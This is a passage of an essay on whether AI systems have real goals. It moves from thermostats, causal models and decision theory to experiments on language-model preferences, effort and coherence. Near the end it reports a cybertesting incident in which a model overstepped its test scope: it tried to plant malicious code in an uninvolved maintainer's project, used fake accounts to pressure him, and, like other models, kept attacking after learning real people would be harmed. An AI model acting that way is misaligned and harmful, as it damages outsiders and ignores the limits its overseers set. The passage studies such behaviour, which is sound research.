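The calculation is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The gas loses 100 bits and the demon's memory gains 100, whichever of them an observer chooses to look at. Losing entropy is also weak evidence of a goal, since hot tea loses entropy as it cools and the room gains more. Samengo accepts that any local fall in entropy, however trivial, may be enough for an observer to ascribe agency. Agency seems to depend so much on the observer because this criterion is so loose, and it would depend less on the observer under a stricter one.

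Interventions can also show that an observer has put the boundary in an unhelpful place. If the demon leaves and the door stays open, the gas spreads out again. If the demon reverses its rule, the gas collects on the right. Samengo similarly notes that an observer who thinks the gas wants to shrink will make bad predictions if the demon is absent on weekends. Samengo also allows that "merits are shared" between observers and the world, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents are only mental constructs. Another difficulty is that Samengo regards observing as goal-directed behaviour, so if every agent needs an observer, the observer seems to need one too. Samengo acknowledges having no finished account of the self.

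Entropy depends on how a system is described, but the physicist Carlo Rovelli argues in *Why do we remember the past and not the future?* (2014) that the choice of description "is not free", because it depends on the variables through which the system interacts with the rest of the world. He uses this in a speculative explanation of why time has a direction. *Pre-big-bang black-hole remnants and the past low entropy* (2018) compares the growth of entropy to the apparent motion of the sky, which depends on our own motion but is not "subjective or mental, or illusory". The point about interactions also applies to a thermostat, whose sensor responds to the temperature of the air and not to the paths of individual molecules, regardless of who is watching.

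### Choosing the causes

Abel and colleagues take their argument about the source of action from Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that the result of their causal test for agents depends on which variables the model includes. If researchers leave the cheese out of the model of the mouse on ice, they will conclude from the test that the mouse values its position for its own sake. But this model is incomplete, and researchers who add the cheese will find that the mouse values its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

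Kenton and colleagues also give an example in which they count two models of the same system as accurate, one with two agents and one with a single agent. In a common design for learning systems, a part called the critic predicts how much reward each action will earn, and a part called the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. In a detailed model, both parts are agents, with the actor pursuing high scores from the critic and the critic pursuing accurate predictions. A coarser model leaves out the critic's predictions and contains one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues reject a third model, in which only the critic is an agent, because it wrongly implies that the system as a whole is not trying to influence the reward.

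Facts about the world can rule out some variables as well. Total cholesterol is an example in *well defined interventions and causal variable choice*. Different kinds of cholesterol affect the heart differently, so the effect of a rise in someone's total depends on which kind rises. *but where do the variables of my causal model come from* proposes, as a general test, that a variable is a good choice if a given value has the same effect whatever underlying details produce that value. The temperature at a thermostat's sensor passes, because 18 degrees turns on the heater whichever molecules are moving fastest.

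The philosopher James Woodward likewise holds that some choices of variable are better than others for studying causes. Rice (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, puts more weight on practical limits, such as which measurements and modelling techniques scientists have. These limits affect which model a researcher uses, but the thermostat responds to the same things even if a researcher with a poor thermometer learns less about them.

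### The broken thermostat

The condition about goals is the hardest of the four, since any system with outputs fits some goal. Abel and colleagues mention a rock that has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also say that we can understand a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having that goal. In their view, we need a further principle to tell meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

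Their description of the thermostat could fit two different faults. In one, the dial has jammed at 20 but everything else works. In the other, the heater has stuck at half power, which, let us suppose, keeps the room 15 degrees warmer than the air outside. The table shows the temperature of the room in each case:

| Device | 5 degrees outside | −5 degrees outside | 5 degrees outside, after someone turns the dial to 17 |
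|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat set to 20 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Dial jammed at 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Heater stuck at half power | 20 | 10 | 20 |

On a mild day, all three rooms are at 20 degrees, and an observer could attribute the same goal to all three devices. On a cold day, the stuck heater's room falls below 20, which shows that the heater never had that goal. The jammed thermostat still keeps its room at 20, but the user can no longer change its target. Saying instead that the stuck heater's goal is to run at half power repeats Shah's trick of reading the goal off the behaviour. The rock has no better claim to its supposed goal, because it would do nothing if its audience started mistaking it for a loaf of bread.

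These tests don't determine every detail of the goal. If someone holds a candle near the jammed thermostat's sensor, the heater goes off and the room gets colder, so the target is 20 degrees at the sensor, not in the room. There may be no answer to whether the goal concerns the temperature of the air there or of the thermostat's own metal parts. A realist can accept this by saying that a thermostat's goal is only as specific as its responses, just as a cloud has a position without a sharp edge.

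A realist should worry more about two incompatible goals that fit equally well. If we have only its moves, Armstrong and Mindermann's chess program is an example, because it may be trying to lose, or trying to win and getting everything backwards. The realist then has to find some further fact, perhaps about how the program works inside, that makes one description true or, if there is none, give up the idea that the program has a definite goal. Dennett's mild realism can tolerate such cases, but a stronger realism can't.

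### Where the threshold lies

Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it is adaptive to. A thermostat adapts its output to the temperature, but it doesn't adapt its rule when someone replaces the heater with a cooler. Both statements are true in any frame. They seem to conflict only when "adaptive" is used without specifying to what, like saying that a house is "to the left" without saying of what.

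People may still disagree about how much adaptation is enough. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) sorts agency into levels and notes that researchers differ over which level counts as agency. Discussions of morality and free will usually assume the fourth level, which a thermostat would almost certainly not reach. A realist can accept that the threshold is a convention, just as a person's height is a fact even though the cutoff for being tall is a convention.

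A realist who wants to rank all systems by how goal-directed they are has a harder problem, because there may be no single scale for this, as there is for height. A chess program can respond to almost any move but can't pick up a piece that falls off the table. A rat can get around many kinds of obstacle but can't play chess. Which is more goal-directed depends on how much weight we give each ability. But each ability is still a fact about the system, and so is the rat's search for food.

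### Goals as dispositions

A realist can draw on these answers by treating a goal as a kind of disposition. The jammed thermostat, for example, would turn on the heater if the room got cold, even during a summer when it never does. Kenton and colleagues' interventions reveal such dispositions but don't create them. Since a fragile glass has a disposition but no goal, the realist needs to say which dispositions count as goals. These could be dispositions to respond to different obstacles in whatever way brings about the same end, in line with Soares's behaviourist sense of wanting.

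This reply still leaves the observer to decide which interventions test a system and which turn it into a different one. Moving a thermostat to a colder room tests it, while rewiring it may produce a new device. With people, the contrast is between giving someone a reason to change her mind and operating on her brain. Hypnosis and drugs fall in between, and we may not be able to classify them without first deciding what belongs to the system. That takes us back to the question of where to draw the system's boundary, though it doesn't affect the clear cases.

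### Goals that keep a system going

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, want to distinguish goals that arise within a system from goals that someone assigns to it. They point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but that the norms governing it have different origins. A user or designer sets the thermostat's target. The thermostat would work just as well at 17 degrees as at 20, and nothing inside it depends on the choice.

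A cell's enzymes control its chemical reactions, but they wear out, and the cell has to make new ones through those same reactions. López-Díaz and Gershenson say a system has organizational closure when the structures that channel its processes are also products of those processes. A cell that stops replacing its enzymes dies, so some conditions are good or bad for it, whatever an observer thinks. López-Díaz and Gershenson regard goal-directedness as maintenance that favours the system's survival, and reserve "agency" for systems that also adjust in advance to what may happen.

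This view also gives a reason for where to draw the boundary. The parts of a cell belong together because they produce and maintain one another. A virus on its own does not produce everything it needs to continue, though it can take part in such an organization inside a host. The description still matters to some extent because, as López-Díaz and Gershenson note, the causal role of a structure can change with the scale of the study. An enzyme may be a fixed part of the machinery over one second and a product that needs replacing over a week. But two biologists who choose the same timescale should find the same rate of decay.

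On this account, the target that people assign to a machine is not the machine's own. López-Díaz and Gershenson limit this claim to the machines people build now, and they allow that a nonliving system could have its own goals if it produced and maintained itself in a comparable way. The view explains well why things can go badly for a cell but not for a thermostat. However, it is too narrow as a test of whether a system is pursuing anything, as is Bedau's requirement of a benefit. A homing missile pursues its target even though it destroys itself when it succeeds, and a hunger striker pursues her cause at the risk of her life. The missile also tracks its target in the same way no matter who chose it.

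### Utility as a state of mind or a summary of choices

Decision theorists have their own version of this dispute. Mentalists think a utility function describes a real state of the person who is choosing, while behaviourists think it only summarizes her choices. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), Dietrich and List defend mentalism against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued for a "mindless economics" in 2008. Dietrich and List accuse them of confusing the evidence for a theory with its content. Just as archaeologists use pots and pans as evidence for theories about how people lived, an economist can use people's choices as evidence for a theory about their minds, even if choices are the only evidence available.

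Their positive argument is that the best theories of economic decisions include preferences and beliefs, and that we should accept the existence of what our best scientific theories require, as physicists do with electrons. They also hold that if something motivates action, as a preference does, that is a sign that it is a mental state. The argument supports treating a utility function as real only where a theory with preferences is the best one available. It gives little support to a thermostat's preferences, because a simple mechanical rule explains a thermostat equally well.

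Dietrich and List illustrate the dispute with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and small apples, the guest takes the small one. No ranking based only on the apples fits both choices. Either a rule of politeness or a desire for the host's approval could explain them. Dietrich and List think there can be a fact about which explanation is correct, and that the two may lead to different predictions in other situations. For instance, a guest who only wanted approval might take the large apple when alone with the fruit bowl.

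A behaviourist could reply that the two explanations then imply different choices, so mentalism isn't needed to tell them apart. The reply works for this example. But behaviourists and mentalists disagree about explanations that would imply the same choice in every possible situation. Mentalists can still look for evidence to separate these in what people say or how they reach their decisions.

Mentalists don't have to treat every feature of a utility function as real, either. Suppose someone's utilities for three apples are 1, 2 and 4. Doubling these numbers and adding 3 gives 5, 7 and 11, which represent the same preferences, including those between gambles. The second apple has twice the utility of the first only on the first scale, but on both scales the gap between the second and third apples is twice the gap between the first and second. As with velocity, some of the numbers depend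 on the frame, but some relations between them don't.

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the better interpretation depends on what the theory is used for. He prefers mentalism for describing how people decide, but thinks we need the behaviourist interpretation for saying how they ought to decide. Whether a system has a goal is a descriptive question, so his argument favours mentalism here.

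Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, disagrees even about description. Preferences in decision theory are about very specific situations, such as drinking coffee on a morning when one isn't running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have a separate mental state for each such situation. Ordinary explanations refer to something much less specific, such as a desire for coffee, which we can infer from the pattern of choices. Thoma therefore treats the theory's preferences as summaries of choice, which also lets economists apply the theory to pigeons and rats without assuming that they think as people do. But Thoma doesn't deny that desires help to cause what people do, so a behaviourist about utility functions can still be a realist about the desire for coffee.

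## Whether present AI systems meet the criteria

Economists apply utility functions to pigeons as well as people, and researchers have applied them to language models. But a pigeon is already hungry when an experiment begins, whereas a language model gets much of its direction from the prompt, the text containing its instructions. The same network may steer towards winning at chess when prompted to win, and towards losing when prompted to let a child win.

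A goal is *assigned* if the model pursues it because the prompt contains an instruction to pursue it, and *persistent* if the model keeps pursuing it under prompts without that instruction. People who worry about AI systems having their own aims mostly worry about persistent goals, but most of the evidence concerns assigned ones.

### Consistent answers about what is better

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that no prompt had assigned. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of possible events, drawn from 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot". The models had to answer A or B. They put each pair in both orders and combined the answers, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

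They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because the answers vary from one occasion to the next, each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time. If the averages differ by only 0.1, the figure is 54%.

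Shah's construction can't produce a good fit here, because each outcome, such as the parrot, must have the same utility in all 499 of its possible comparisons. The models' answers could easily have failed to fit, but they fitted better as models became larger and more capable. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the rate for the largest models was below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its results.

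Consistency alone is a weak sign of a goal, because a program that always picked the longer description would never produce a cycle of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues have better evidence. They tested models on 20 small scenarios in which, for example, one starting state led to a good result 70% of the time and another only 20%. The larger models tended to value each state according to where it led, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

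Some of the rankings were disturbing. The researchers fitted a curve, U = a·ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country to find which numbers of lives had equal utility. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The model might deny this preference if asked directly.

Still, all of these answers were about imaginary events. An actor who knows a character well can consistently say what the character would prefer without necessarily acting on those preferences after the play. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had increasingly similar utilities, and suspect that overlapping training data caused this. That overlap could produce similar answers whether the models had absorbed values from the texts or only learned to report them.

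### Whether preferred outcomes motivate

A person who cares about saving lives will usually work harder when lives depend on the work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They repeated the choice experiment with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

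Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition and named something that a sponsor would fund if the entry won. In one version, this outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged which entry was better without seeing what the sponsor had offered. The researchers made 8,400 such comparisons, and ran similar ones in which they changed something else in the prompt:

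| First version of the prompt | Second version | Judges preferred the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urges strong effort | Does not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Sponsor funds something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Chance is 50%, so the preferred outcomes made little or no difference. They had no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas urging effort did in 25 of them, so the models evidently had room to improve. Wider gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize.

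The comparison with urging effort is weak evidence about what would motivate the models, because a request for effort is an instruction. The models responded partly by writing more, about 17 extra words per essay and 66 per failure report, which shows that they follow instructions. A preference also leads to action only when combined with a belief, and the models may not have believed the sponsor's offer. An animal lover might not work harder on an essay just because a stranger's message promised to rescue pandas. The harmful outcomes made the work worse, which is some evidence that the models did believe the offer, although a model could also react to unpleasant wording without believing it.

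Zhou and Ackerman point out that they could not afford to test the latest frontier models, and that preferences might guide behaviour in settings they didn't try. They also describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. For the models in these studies, a fitted utility function is a good predictor of what a model will choose or recommend when asked, but a poor predictor of how well it will perform tasks, which a persistent goal ought to affect.

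### Not trying and not being able

To tell a weak model from an unwilling one, Everitt and his colleagues use this ratio in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose the task is to stack two of five blocks into the tallest possible tower, and picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. Two models both average 16.5 cm, which is 1.5 cm above random. The first measures the blocks so badly that it could not have done better, so it scores 1.5/1.5 = 1. The second measures well enough to have reached 17 cm, so it left some of its ability unused and scores only 1.5/2 = 0.75.

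To estimate that ability, the researchers gave the model each part of the job as a separate task, such as finding the height of a single block. Each measurement was typically off by about 10%, but the model could take unlimited measurements, and averaging four would halve the error. The researchers measured the error in its estimates and simulated the towers it would have built with errors of that size.

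A spring 2025 study tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers, but no better than the others when it also had to decide which towers to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability.

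The method could mistake poor planning for a lack of effort, because a model might measure and build well without seeing how the steps fit together. The researchers read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though in some tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. A model could also score lower, and appear lazy, because it is persistently pursuing a different goal. For example, it may stop measuring because training has taught it to keep its answers short.

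The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. In a further test, their towers collapsed partway through, and the models that rebuilt them most persistently mostly scored high elsewhere too. So a model's readiness to use its abilities seems to persist across tasks, even though the goal changes with the prompt. It is uncertain how far this applies to current agents, because the researchers had to leave out models that reason at length before acting. Those models often made up the environment's replies.

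### Failures that repeat and failures that scatter

An unmotivated model and a model with the wrong goal may both fail, but the second should fail in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to ask what AI failures look like. They give a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

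Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. Incoherence is the variance's share of the error. Suppose the right answer is 10:

| Answers, equally often | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 11 or 15 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| 7 or 13 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 9.9 or 10.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 100% |

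The researchers applied versions of this measure to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Longer attempts at the same question were also much more incoherent than shorter ones, despite being about equally accurate. Difficulty therefore cannot fully explain the result, although a commenter on the paper argued that it was trivial because harder tasks take longer and cause more slips.

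Model size had no such consistent effect. Among the Qwen3 models, which ranged up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the larger models' errors on easy questions were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose as size increased, but this trend was noisy.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the results on model size mostly contradict the paper's conclusion. For the Gemma3 models, incoherence fell as size increased in four of five groups of questions. The post's main complaint is that the word "incoherence" suggests a system that cannot stick to a purpose. If the correct answer is 10, a model that always answers 9.9 or 10.1 is almost perfect but counts as 100% incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. One commenter added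 that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, so an excellent player could be rated incoherent.

A member of the paper's team replied that they agreed with some of the criticism and that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for alignment. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and distinguished this from whether a model's errors are consistent within a single attempt. The distinction matters greatly for questions about goals, because a model might pursue one wrong aim throughout its first attempt and a different one throughout its second. The measure would count much of that error as variance, even though the model pursued an aim in each attempt.

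The paper also reports a survey by one of its authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, in which people judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent. Another commenter thought the survey mixed up whether an entity has a single, well-defined aim with whether its parts work against each other. By the first standard, a thermostat is more coherent than Google, but this only shows that Google pursues more aims.

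### "Dynamical systems, not optimizers"

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence, which is that language models, "prior to reinforcement learning, are dynamical systems, but not optimizers". Their blog post originally made this claim without that qualification, though it added that developers have to train a model to act as an optimizer. They later revised the post to say that large models are "natively" dynamical systems.

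A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, so the description fits planets, thermostats and brains. It also fits Flint's program for finding the square root of 2, which replaces its guess x at each step with

x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

Yet this program is also Flint's main example of an optimizing system. The paper contains another example, steepest descent, a standard method that repeatedly steps downhill towards the lowest value of a function. The researchers trained small networks to imitate it to see whether networks can learn to optimize. Steepest descent is itself a rule for moving from one state to the next. We therefore can't infer whether a language model is an optimizer from the fact that it is a dynamical system.

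The researchers add that optimizers of a fixed quantity have "measure zero" among dynamical systems. Roughly, this means that a system picked at random would have no chance of being one, just as a random point on a line has no chance of being exactly a whole number. The critical post responds with a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 observes that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero. Developers don't pick systems at random, and training has produced both kinds.

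Despite this objection, a more modest claim is probably right: AI systems won't act as optimizers unless somebody works hard to make them do so. But developers are working hard on it, and they now use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks with checkable results. The question is then whether models first learn the right target or first learn to pursue a target reliably. In the steepest descent experiment, larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, and Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective before they could follow it reliably over many steps.

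This is weak evidence about wrong goals, because the training data contained only one objective and the small networks had no other to learn by mistake. Their bias came from a lack of skill, as the critical post notes. The agent that ran to the coin's old place, however, learned a target that fitted its training as well as the intended one did, and it then failed repeatedly in the same way. Both kinds of failure therefore occur, and neither the definition of a dynamical system nor the imitation experiment shows which will be more common in future systems.

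### Longer tasks

Models can keep getting better at long tasks even if their errors become more incoherent as tasks get longer, because incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. Suppose a model's average error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while the variance's share of it rises from 50% to 90%. The variance itself has fallen from 0.20 to 0.09, so the model has become more reliable as well as more accurate.

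METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take people and measures which ones models can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November. METR's original results had shown that the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update added much longer tasks, and some of the models' abilities were still improving exponentially. The models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

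The gains on long tasks matter for Soares's behaviourist sense of wanting, because a system can rarely finish a long project without recovering from surprises. They are good evidence that leading models in late 2026 can keep pursuing an assigned goal through many setbacks, at least when a computer can check the result. They are not evidence that a model keeps any goal after the task ends. Failures on judgment tasks don't show that a model lacks goals, because it may try hard to design a useful test without knowing what would make the test useful.

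### Replaying an incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models can break into computer systems. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it tried to plant malicious code in a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

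During the attack, the model had described the people it was targeting as invented characters, so it may have acted on a mistaken belief. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They stopped the long task at the point where the model was about to submit the code and edited the summary of earlier work it relied on, adding as many as 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating the results of its actions so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

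The new information changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. After about four additions, most of its answers described an attack as harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every observed run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

These replays resemble Kenton and colleagues' causal test, because the researchers changed the apparent effects of the model's actions and watched whether it acted differently. Whether a real person would suffer made little difference to its behaviour, but an explicit prohibition made a large one. This fits a model that pursues its assigned task, mostly respects stated limits, and gives little weight to harm that nobody has told it to avoid. It is also evidence against a mistaken belief having caused the attack, because the model still attacked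 after the belief was corrected, at least according to its own reports.

The attack was probably a means to the assigned goal, but these results alone don't prove it. Dickinson tested his rats by making the reward unattractive, whereas the additions here left the protected data as valuable as before and only gave the attack a drawback. Telling the model that it had already retrieved the data would be a closer parallel. If it then dropped the attack, that would confirm that the attack had served the task. If it carried on, it might be acting out of something like habit or pursuing another goal.

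Other models behaved like Mythos 5. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The gap between what the models said and what they did was less clear when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, and it may have behaved better partly because it suspected that it was being tested. A model's guesses about its situation complicate any test of this kind. The replays were simulations, and a model that privately recognized this could have continued without expecting to hurt anyone.

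The incident also shows that the measure in *The Hot Mess of AI* is a poor guide to a single run. Suppose we treat the 43 runs as attempts at one task, and score a run 1 if the model went out of scope and 0 if it did not. The average is 0.21, so the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance 0.17, and by that measure the failure is 79% incoherent. Yet in the most serious run, the model pursued an end with some persistence. It submitted the code and then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

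### Assigned and persistent goals

How strong the evidence is depends on the criterion, and so does where the goal came from:

| Criterion | What the experiments found | Models | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent preferences | Few circular choices between described outcomes | 23 models from 2025 or earlier, then seven in 2026 | Not the prompt |
| Full use of ability | Incomplete in most models | Eight models in spring 2025 | The prompt |
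| Recovery from setbacks | Completion of increasingly long tasks | Leading models up to late 2026 | The prompt |
| Dependence on effects | Fetching a key mainly when it is useful | GPT-OSS-20B | The prompt |
| Planning inside the network | Preparing a rhyme before reaching it | Claude 3.5 Haiku and several open models | The prompt |

The preferences over outcomes are the only goals in the table that no prompt assigned, and they made no clear difference to the quality of the models' work. Avoiding harm, as seen in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, is a better candidate for a persistent goal. The models did worse work on average for harmful causes, across several kinds of writing, though no prompt asked them to. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. If this is a goal, it is one the developers wanted the models to have. But the same kind of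 training did not stop Mythos 5 from continuing its attack, so either the aim applies in few situations or an assigned task easily overrides it.

Unintended cues can also pull a model away from its assigned goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the model sometimes collected a key that was no use to it. This more likely reflects how often keys matter in the stories and games the model learned from than a persistent desire for keys. To support the claim that the model has such a desire, researchers would have to show that it goes out of its way for keys under many different prompts.

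Every such model could also be described as having a single persistent goal, to do whatever the prompt asks, or more simply as taking on each goal as it comes. Both descriptions predict a good deal of its behavior. We can learn what people want for themselves by watching what they do when nobody is giving them tasks, but a language model usually does nothing between prompts. Researchers therefore have to create similar conditions, for example by giving an agent spare time after its task or by changing the task halfway through. A model with only assigned goals should drop the old task when the new one arrives. If it secretly finished the old task first, or tried to prevent the change, that would be evidence of a goal that had outlasted its prompt.
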